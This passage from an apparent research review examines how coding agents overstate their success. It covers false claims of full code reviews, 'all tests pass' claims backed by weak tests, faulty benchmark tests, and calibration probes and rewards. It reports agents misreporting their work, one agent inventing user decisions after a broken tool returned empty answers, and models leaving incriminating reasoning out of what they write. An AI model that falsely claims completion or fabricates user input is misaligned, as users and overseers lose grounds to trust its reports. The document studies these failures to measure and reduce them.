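Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read part of every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more, so the false claim did not cause the extra misses. Detection depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

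OverclaimBench therefore measures whether agents did the work they reported, not whether the code they write is correct. The two are connected because unfinished work lets defects through, and a false report gives the user no reason to look for them. Of the defects the agents missed, 58% were in runs with a misleading report. But another 20% were in runs where the agent had read at least part of every file. An agent can truthfully say that it looked at everything and still miss a third of the defects, so an accurate report of the work is weak evidence that the result is right.

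These rates probably don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. But their definition of reading is lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that counted as covering every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

Smyth and colleagues also required six of the models to delegate part of the review to subagents (agents that work for the main one). More runs then covered every file. The models still skipped files in some runs, and they misled the user in 83% to 100% of those, depending on the model.

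### What "all tests pass" can mean

Agents often support claims of success by saying their tests pass. In BOBA-Bench, however, passing tests were little evidence that the work was right, possibly because the tests barely check the results.

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files in 2,807 GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. A program searched the added lines for assertions, the statements that make a test fail if a result is wrong.

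Only 19.8% of the changes contained a strong check, such as comparing an output with an expected value or confirming that the code raises the right error. The other 80.2% had weak checks or none, but not all of these merely ran the code. Weak checks include tests that a value exists, that a condition is true, or that one function called another, and some of these do check behaviour. A change to an existing test file may also add no assertions because the file already has enough.

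New test files avoid the second problem. The share of these files with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also produced 65% of the pull requests in the data, so it strongly affects the overall figure. All five agents have changed a lot since then.

Even an assertion about the right function can pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that had to fix a `flush` method in the web framework Django, which should send any waiting output immediately. The agent left the method broken and made every write flush the output instead. Django's test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again and then checks only that a flush happened at some point, so it passed, and the agent claimed to have fixed the method. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and then called the method, no flush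 followed.

### A study with few over-claims

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) found far fewer false claims of success. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) each worked through small web applications in three steps, and hidden tests graded every step. Dhuri counted a claim of completion as an over-claim if the code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests, which was true of 11 of the 209 claims (about 5%).

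All 11 over-claims came from Codex CLI when the repository contained a one-page file of coding rules. One rule required an idempotency key, an identifier that prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice, for any operation a caller might repeat. Codex CLI applied this rule in parts of the applications where the task had not asked for a key. The hidden tests sent no key, so they failed, while the agent's own tests passed. Its average score on the hidden tests was 67.7% with the rules file and 99.0% without it. The 11 over-claims involved only four applications, because later steps inherited the first step's mistake.

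Dhuri read every message that a text search had flagged as an over-claim, including some from separate security tasks, and overturned only two of 15 flags, so strict checking does not explain the low rate. A more likely reason is that the agents rarely failed badly. With the rules file, Codex CLI passed fewer than half of the hidden tests in 12 steps and claimed completion in 11 of them, but no other agent fell below half at any step. The study therefore shows that over-claims are rare when agents nearly always succeed, but it gives little reassurance about what agents report when they fail.

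The definitions also matter, since an agent that passed 60% of the hidden tests and announced that it had finished would not count as over-claiming. In AgentSWE, where the tasks were much harder and a report counted as false if the agent's own records contradicted it, nine of 61 reports were false.

### What developers measure

AI companies now run their own tests for false success claims and publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

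OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the card's closest headline figure for false claims of success, but it combines several kinds of misconduct, so those claims could have fallen by more or less than half.

Anthropic measured how often its models summarise their code dishonestly. The rate was 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card for Fable 5. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs. The tests use different tasks, so both results can be right, but the first would be a poor guide to how the model reports on a long review. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less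 honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false.

### Mistake, careless wording or deception

A transcript can show that a report is false, but it rarely shows why the agent made it. An agent that writes "done" about failing code was mistaken if, when asked, it would have put the chance of success at 95%, careless in its wording if it would have put it at 60%, and deceptive if it would have put it at 5%. None of these studies collected a probability estimate from the agent at the moment of the report.

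Mistaken belief plausibly explains many false claims that code works. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested usually gave failing patches a high chance of success. Mistaken belief is less plausible when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, because the agent's context records what it read. Even then, the agent may have lost track during a long task or repeated what a subagent told it.

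*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent that was supposed to interview a user about a project, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each one and saved them as the user's own. Its written reasoning also treated the inventions as real ("The user selected 'Keep both versions'"), so it is hard to tell whether the agent knew they were invented. The judging rules class this as severe because the agent had no basis for its claims, which is a reasonable standard for conduct but doesn't establish what the agent knew.

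The agent later admitted that it had made up the decisions. Yang and colleagues also relied on such admissions to find their cases. An admission is good evidence that a claim was wrong, but it doesn't reliably show what the agent knew when it made the claim, because the agent wrote it after the user complained.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could produce false reports without any plan to deceive. Graders that can't check the work may reward reports that sound complete. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does what it reports, so it never learns that claiming to finish the work and finishing it are different goals. Both would lead to the same kind of transcript. OpenAI blamed the first cause for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released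 after that change, still falsely claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

The strongest evidence of deception would be written reasoning in which the agent notes that a test failed and then decides to report success. The absence of such reasoning is weaker evidence of honesty as models gain more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more of this control than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

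## Audits of the hidden tests themselves

A model looks less overconfident than it is when hidden tests pass wrong programs, and more overconfident than it is when they reject correct ones. Audits have found both kinds of error in collections of contest problems, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

### EvalPlus

Liu and colleagues used a tool called EvalPlus to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+ in 2023. For each task, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs and asked for harder ones, which gave about 30 new inputs. A program then produced about 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers also wrote conditions that every input must meet, so that no program would fail on an input the task doesn't allow.

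Nearly all of the 26 models scored lower on the extended tests. The last column of the table is calculated from the two scores.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Wrong programs that pass the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 51% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 24% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 27% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 13% |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 8% |

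Measuring GPT-4's stated-confidence gap on the original tests would have understated it by about 12 points. The ranking also changed, with ChatGPT tying WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beating Phind-CodeLlama on HumanEval but trailing both on HumanEval+. These differences are small, however. ChatGPT solved two fewer tasks than WizardCoder-CodeLlama on HumanEval+.

Extra tests take their expected outputs from a reference solution, so a mistake in that solution can make the tests wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions: ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were too slow. One solution, meant to check whether dates are valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets. Nobody had noticed because no original test used such a date. If the researchers had added one without correcting the reference solution, the new test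 would have rejected correct programs. They rewrote all the reference solutions.

The choice of tests mattered much more than their number. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on about 11 tests per task selected to run every branch of the reference solution. It scored 78.7% on about 14 tests per task selected because they had caught other models' wrong programs, close to its 76.2% on the full set of 764.

### How many tests are enough

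Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical answer to the title question of *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* for contest problems. They build a matrix with one row per wrong program and one column per official test, entering 1 where the program fails the test and 0 where it passes. Suppose three wrong programs and three tests give the rows 001, 010 and 011. The third row is the sum of the other two, so only two rows are independent and the matrix has rank 2.

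The rank is an upper limit on the number of tests needed. If the rank is k, then k of the columns can be scaled and added to produce all the others. A program with a 0 in each of those k columns must then have a 0 in every column, so the k tests reject every wrong program that the full set rejects. In the example, the second and third tests are enough. Sometimes fewer than k tests are enough, because a single test may catch several kinds of mistake.

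Luo and colleagues built a benchmark of 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs from more than two million contest submissions. For each problem, they chose as many wrong programs as the rank, with failures that overlap as little as possible. The average is 10.7 programs per problem, so about 11 well-chosen official tests would suffice for the mistakes collected for a typical problem, though a new model may make others.

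Finding such tests is hard without the official ones. Luo and colleagues tried five ways of generating tests with 13 models, and the best combination rejected only about 60% of the chosen programs. The researchers had removed programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests and had limited the number of similar mistakes, so the other 40% is not an ordinary false-acceptance rate.

### Stricter tests and correct programs

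*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reported that generated tests and filtering had cut the estimated false-positive rate of CodeContests, a large public collection of contest problems, from 62% to 4%. That estimate depends on the number of programs sampled for each problem, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates in later audits.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, built new tests for the same collection. They wanted to reward models for fast code, and weak tests would reward code that is fast but wrong. A model wrote small programs to generate new inputs, and at least two trusted human solutions had to agree on each expected output. On 257 problems, the new tests cut the mean false-acceptance rate for wrong human submissions from 8.27% to 2.11%. The original median was only 0.60%, so most of the weakness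 was in a minority of problems. Problems with a rate above 20% fell from 43 to 8.

The share of supposedly correct submissions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. The first figure was near 100% because the researchers had kept only solutions that passed the original tests. A new failure can mean that the input is invalid, the problem allows several right answers, or the "correct" solution was wrong. The tests' false-rejection rate (the probability that a correct program fails) was therefore at most about 10%.

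An error of that size could still reverse the bias. For a model with a true pass rate of 40%, the measured rate would be about 45% with the original tests and, if every rejected solution really was correct, about 37% with the new ones. These figures describe the new tests before Chambon and colleagues filtered them. They then removed tests that too many trusted solutions failed. They also removed problems on which more than a quarter of the trusted solutions still failed or more than 5% of the wrong solutions still passed.

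*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured both error rates against official contest verdicts. Its system first has a model write three programs that check whether an input is legal, and keeps the one that best classifies 40 legal and nearly legal examples. The model then generates every small input, large and extreme inputs, and inputs meant to slow down inefficient programs. The table compares these tests with four public collections on 7,538 problems and about 196,000 human submissions, half of them correct.

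| Tests | Agreement with official verdicts | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 80.7% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |

All five sets reject correct programs more often than they accept wrong ones, and Zhou and colleagues often trace this to illegal inputs. Chambon and colleagues had already discarded the worst problems, so the near-perfect starting rate in the 2026 study need not conflict with the 46.3% for CodeContests. They cite an earlier finding that the tests for more than 4,000 problems in the collection reject nearly all correct submissions.

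On 720 newer problems, AutoCode agreed with the official verdicts 98.7% of the time, with both error rates just above 1%. A stronger model wrote those tests and language models wrote the submissions, so the improvement doesn't show that the newer problems were easier to test. Contest problems are also unusually easy to audit because they have official verdicts, which changes to real software lack.

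### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented the benchmark as a more reliable subset of SWE-bench. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

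- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. One task asks a tool in the pylint project to read Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One sympy task describes a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
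- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were difficult for o3. The audit did not cover the benchmark's other 362 tasks. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

Contamination raises scores. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Memorization helps most where the tests are unfair, because the original fix contains names and details that the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned that Django 4.1 had added the `edit_only` parameter, which the tests required but the description did not explicitly ask for.

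SWE-bench Verified also has weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that adds tests for code the existing tests don't reach, then writes plausible but wrong patches and more tests to reject them. Its tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

An inspection of all 500 tasks found 53 in which the added tests required behaviour specific to the original developers' fix, and the researchers corrected those tests before counting rejections. *SWE-ABS* treats 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks affected, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The two can be very different, since a test that requires one particular error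 message may reject one correct patch or nearly all of them.

### Tests that demand unstated behaviour

Each test in these benchmarks comes from the change that originally fixed the issue and was written to check that one fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* gives an example from Django in which a date-selection widget crashes when it receives a very large year. The only requirement in the issue is that the widget not crash. The test passes only if the widget returns "0-0-0", although returning the submitted values, as the widget does for other invalid dates, would also fix the crash.

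To find such tests, the study had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's specification and tests, and flagged a task if both models judged that a reasonable correct fix could fail the tests. On tasks already known to be fair or unfair, the pair flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

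Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so the study also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen their tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, which would raise scores by up to 12 points. But loosened tests can let wrong patches through. When the study forced the model to loosen tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so the 61% probably overstates how many patches were correct.

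*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used a stricter standard of proof on SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. A task counted as unfair only if an agent wrote an alternative fix that was judged correct but failed the tests when run. This was true of 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%. An agent trained on such tasks can lose reward for correct work. One rejected alternative is enough to count a task, so the 48% again doesn't measure how often the tests reject correct patches.

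### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents and a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while engineers working separately put the number at 249 (34.1%).

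The faults again include overly strict tests, missing requirements and weak tests. Engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The real share may be higher, because the initial filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include incorrect code that passed a weak test.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, puts much more emphasis on weak tests, many of which barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email. In another task, the project's "is not one of" operator mistakenly behaved like "is one of", and the tests required this wrong behavior.

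*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). In 247 cases the main defect was in the grading setup or environment, and many of those repairs only limited which test files to run, so the 66% is not the share of tasks that gave wrong verdicts. In 141 cases the tests required something the instruction never stated. For example, one instruction told agents to fall back on a folder name, so they reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". After engineers rewrote an instruction, a colleague who had not seen the original task had to solve it from the new text alone.

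Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solves 95.5%. Flaws in the benchmark may therefore have caused many of the failures that frontier models still had on the old version, though the added requirements also make some tasks easier.

The old version also produced undeserved passes. One frontier model copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and it solved only 237 of those tasks once Dan and colleagues blocked access to the fixes. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

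### Correcting a measured gap

Let p be the true share of correct programs, r the false-rejection rate and b the false-acceptance rate. The measured pass rate is then

m = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)b

Solving for the true rate gives

p = (m − b) ÷ (1 − r − b)

In the SWE-bench Pro experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex had a gap of 38 points after the standard review (73% stated, 35% passing). Of every 100 patches, 65 failed. If the tests wrongly rejected one in ten of those 65, the true pass rate would be 41.5% and the gap 31.5 points. To erase the gap, 38 of the 65 failed patches (about 58%) would have to be correct. This share is the gap divided by the failure rate.

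| Model and type of review | Stated | Passing | Failures that would have to be wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, standard | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, bug-finding | 61% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, standard | 77% | 22% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, bug-finding | 62% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, standard | 61% | 27% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, bug-finding | 47% | 27% | 27% |

The two audit results above 58% measure different things from that figure. OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of difficult tasks, and a patch for an unfair task can still be wrong. The 61% from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* covers only failures on flagged tasks, and the share falls to about 35% when all failures of the same 30 submissions are counted. In BOBA-Bench, a model classified about 17% of failures as caused by the hidden tests.

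The most direct estimate of the error rates of SWE-bench Pro's tests comes from Datacurve, a company that promotes a competing benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve took 30 random tasks, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. The tests rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. Because these errors partly cancel, correcting for them would raise GPT-5.2-Codex's pass rate only from 35% to about 39%, or (0.35 − 0.085) ÷ 0.675, and its gap would be about 34 points.

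These rates can't apply to every model. With r = 0.24, even a model that was always right would pass only 76% of the time, but OpenAI reports a score of 80.3% on the same benchmark. Memorised or copied fixes may explain the difference.

A more pessimistic calculation assumes that GPT-5.2-Codex failed all of the 35% of SWE-bench Pro tasks that the two judges flagged, and that 61% of those patches were correct, as the regrading suggested for SWE-bench Verified. About 21 of the 65 failures per 100 tasks would then be wrongful, leaving a gap of about 17 points. The judges also missed some unfair tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and counting those would reduce the gap to about 12 points. Weak tests would widen the gap, by 7 points if a fifth of the passing patches were wrong, as *SWE-ABS* found on SWE-bench Verified.

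Faulty tests could therefore account for a large part of this gap, but probably not all of it. The 20-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 after a bug-finding review is less certain, because a wrongful rejection rate below the 35% estimated for SWE-bench Verified could explain all of it.

Test errors also make a model's confidence look worse at separating correct patches from wrong ones. If the errors are unrelated to confidence, they multiply the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − u − v, where u is the share of passing patches that are wrong and v is the share of failing patches that are correct. Datacurve's rates imply that both are about 15% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its AUROC of 0.58 after the standard review would then be about 0.61 without these errors, which is still weak.

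False rejections matter more for better models. Suppose the hidden tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept no incorrect ones. A model that is right 40% of the time then passes 36% of tasks, and only 6% of its failures are correct solutions. A model that is right 95% of the time passes 85.5%, and two thirds of its failures are correct solutions. If the second model states 95% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is 9.5 points higher than its pass rate on the benchmark.

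## Trials of ways to narrow the gap

Remedies differ in what they change. Platt scaling changes only the confidence a model reports, while a bug-finding review adds information on which to base that confidence. DryRUN's planning steps change the code, as do failure messages from outside the model. A system that hides low-confidence programs changes which code a developer accepts.

Rescaling confidence scores can remove the stated-confidence gap without helping anyone choose between programs. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, rescaled the average token probability of a DeepSeek-Coder agent that solved 35.6% of its Python tasks. The resulting ECE was almost perfect at 0.002, but the AUROC was near chance at 0.52, and the Brier score of 0.230 was no better than always guessing 35.6%.

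### Reading an agent's internal states

Mammen and colleagues then looked inside the model for a better way to predict whether an agent's run will succeed. They tested the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates for every token, in three open models that worked for up to ten turns on Bash, SQL or Python tasks.

Their main method, the Action Representation Probe, has three steps:

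1. It reads the final layer's numbers at the last token of each action, just before the action runs. It leaves out the final "submit" command, so that it can't judge a run by how it ended.
2. It averages these numbers over the run and compresses them to 64 values that keep as much of the variation as possible.
3. A logistic regression, fitted to runs with known results, turns the 64 values into a probability. Platt scaling then adjusts that probability.

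A second method uses 28 measures of how far the internal state moves between the task description, the agent's reasoning, its actions and the feedback. Mammen and colleagues compared both methods with the average token probability and with 48 features of how token probabilities change during a run. They fitted every predictor on four fifths of the tasks and tested it on the rest, rotating so that each task was tested once. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor.

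| Agent and tasks | Pass rate | Average token probability | Token-probability features | Movement of internal state | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
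| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The action probe beat both token-based predictors in eight of the nine settings. Its Brier skill score ranged from 0.04 to 0.31, while rescaled token confidence in Rathnasuriya and Yang's study never exceeded 0.041. The probe did worst on DeepSeek's Bash runs, possibly because about 200 runs, of which about 45 succeeded, is little data for a predictor with 64 inputs.

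The study didn't test stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether the probe is better than asking the agent how confident it is. The agent attempted each task only once, so the probe may detect hard tasks rather than failed attempts. Because the probe averages over a whole run, the results don't show that it could stop a failing agent early.

The test tasks always came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so transfer to other kinds of work is unknown. Results from question answering are discouraging. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple probe to a model's answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The probe's AUROC was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the model's stated confidence. On six other question sets, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.53 and its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.38. Gros and Devanbu's probe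 for faulty lines of code also lost more than half its skill on an unfamiliar benchmark.

A probe adds almost no computing time, but it needs access to the model's internal states, which most commercial services don't offer. It also needs test results from past runs of the same model, and a developer would probably have to refit it after every model update.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A developer can instead train the model to state better probabilities. Damani and colleagues have the model give an answer and a confidence q, then reward both. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

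reward = y − (q − y)²

An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns, on average,

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The squared difference is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If a program has a 40% chance of passing, the model earns 0.16 on average by stating 0.4, and −0.09 by stating 0.9. It would earn 0.4 on average in both cases under pass-or-fail grading.

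The reward for correctness is essential because a model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by writing programs that are certain to fail and giving them zero confidence. Some calibration penalties cause this problem even with the correctness reward. For example, if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result, a program with a 50% chance of passing, rated 50%, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a certain failure rated 0.

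On HotpotQA, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward gave an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary pass-or-fail training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. The AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model learned to do more than report its average success rate. On the six other question sets, the ECE was 0.21, still much better than the 0.46 after pass-or-fail training.

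Damani and colleagues evaluated the method on question answering and mathematics, but not on code. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) later applied it to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on programming tasks.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench v5 pass rate | ECE | AUROC | HumanEval+ pass rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.8% | 0.48 | 0.63 | 90.2% | 0.08 | 0.80 |
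| Pass or fail only | 32.0% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 94.4% | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Combined reward of Damani and colleagues | 26.7% | 0.23 | 0.79 | 93.1% | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Separate rewards for code and confidence | 31.4% | 0.22 | 0.80 | 94.7% | 0.03 | 0.91 |

The combined reward made confidence much more informative, but it improved the LiveCodeBench pass rate less than half as much as pass-or-fail training did. This doesn't contradict the formula, which describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it. In an overconfident model, updates that make correct answers more likely can also raise confidence, so the two parts of the reward can conflict.

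The method in the last row of the table avoids most of the loss by separating the updates. Test results affect only the solution tokens, and the accuracy of the stated confidence affects only the tokens that state it. The confidence target mixes the attempt's own result with the share of all eight attempts at the task that passed.

This version also has a flaw, because it penalises the distance from the target instead of the squared distance. Suppose six of eight attempts pass and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.875 for each attempt that passed and 0.375 for each that failed. A model that can't tell which attempts passed minimises its average penalty by stating 0.875, although the true probability is 0.75.

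The Brier-style penalty may be unnecessary if training also compares confidence across tasks. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards computed over several questions at once and reports that removing the Brier term then made little difference or helped.

All these methods depend on the tests that supply y. With the weak tests in the earlier retry example, a model trained to predict the test result of each single attempt perfectly would still be 18 points overconfident about correctness.

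### Training agents to predict eventual success

An agent also needs to know during an attempt whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state, with every action, the probability that the whole attempt would reach its goal. Each stated probability c earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. The tasks were household chores in a text simulator (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), and none involved coding.

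A confidence score can predict success across many steps just by reflecting how easy the task is or how long the attempt has run, since failed attempts often run longer than successful ones. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a predictor based only on the step number. Hathidara therefore measured the AUROC in four ways: over all steps, between the average ratings of different tasks, between successful and failed attempts at the same task, and between those attempts at the same step.

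In a first experiment on recorded runs, training raised the AUROC of the model's confidence over all steps from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained confidence was close to chance. The exact form of the reward made little difference on WebShop, where six versions, including one based on absolute distance, had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 with overlapping intervals.

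Hathidara then trained agents as they acted in ALFWorld, using four variants of the reward. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mostly because the agents learned that success was rare. Their average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Always guessing 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054.

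The agents got better at judging which tasks they could do. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Task success stayed about the same. But the agents became no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same ALFWorld task. On TextWorld, they improved at this in the first few steps, though the advantage disappeared over the full run.

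If the same pattern held for code, this training could help a developer decide which tasks to give an agent, but not choose between two patches the agent wrote for the same issue. The training would also require several graded attempts at each task, and if the tests used for grading were weak, the agent would again learn to expect success too often.

### Showing only code on which samples agree

*Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, October 2024) introduced HonestCoder, an early system for deciding which code to show. It has a model write 20 programs for a task and compares every pair, combining four kinds of similarity: the text, the syntax, the flow of data between variables, and numerical summaries of meaning from another model. If the average similarity is above a threshold, HonestCoder shows the programs. Otherwise it tells the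 user that it can't solve the task.

Li and colleagues tested HonestCoder with four models on Python and Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP tasks. Its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.74, compared with 0.52 to 0.59 for average token probability and 0.49 to 0.56 for asking the model whether its code was right. When HonestCoder used only a standard measure of text similarity, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so most of the signal came from how similar the programs' text was.

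Deciding whether to show programs was easier for HonestCoder than choosing a correct one would have been, because Li and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of five programs passed the tests. A decision to show five programs could therefore be scored as correct even if four of them were wrong. Some of HonestCoder's success may also come from recognising easy tasks. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on Python, a classifier that read only the task description had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.64 for HonestCoder.

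HonestCoder doesn't run any code, so it works on unfinished projects and avoids the risk of executing unsafe programs. It needs 20 generations per task. It also needs test results from similar tasks to set its weights and threshold. Similarity between programs can mislead, because two correct programs may use different algorithms and two nearly identical programs may differ in an operator that determines whether they are correct.

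Valentin and colleagues compared samples by their outputs instead of their text and found that samples can still agree on a mistake. Checking for agreement missed more of Claude 4 Sonnet's failures than of Llama 3 8B's, so HonestCoder may miss more of the mistakes that remain as models improve.

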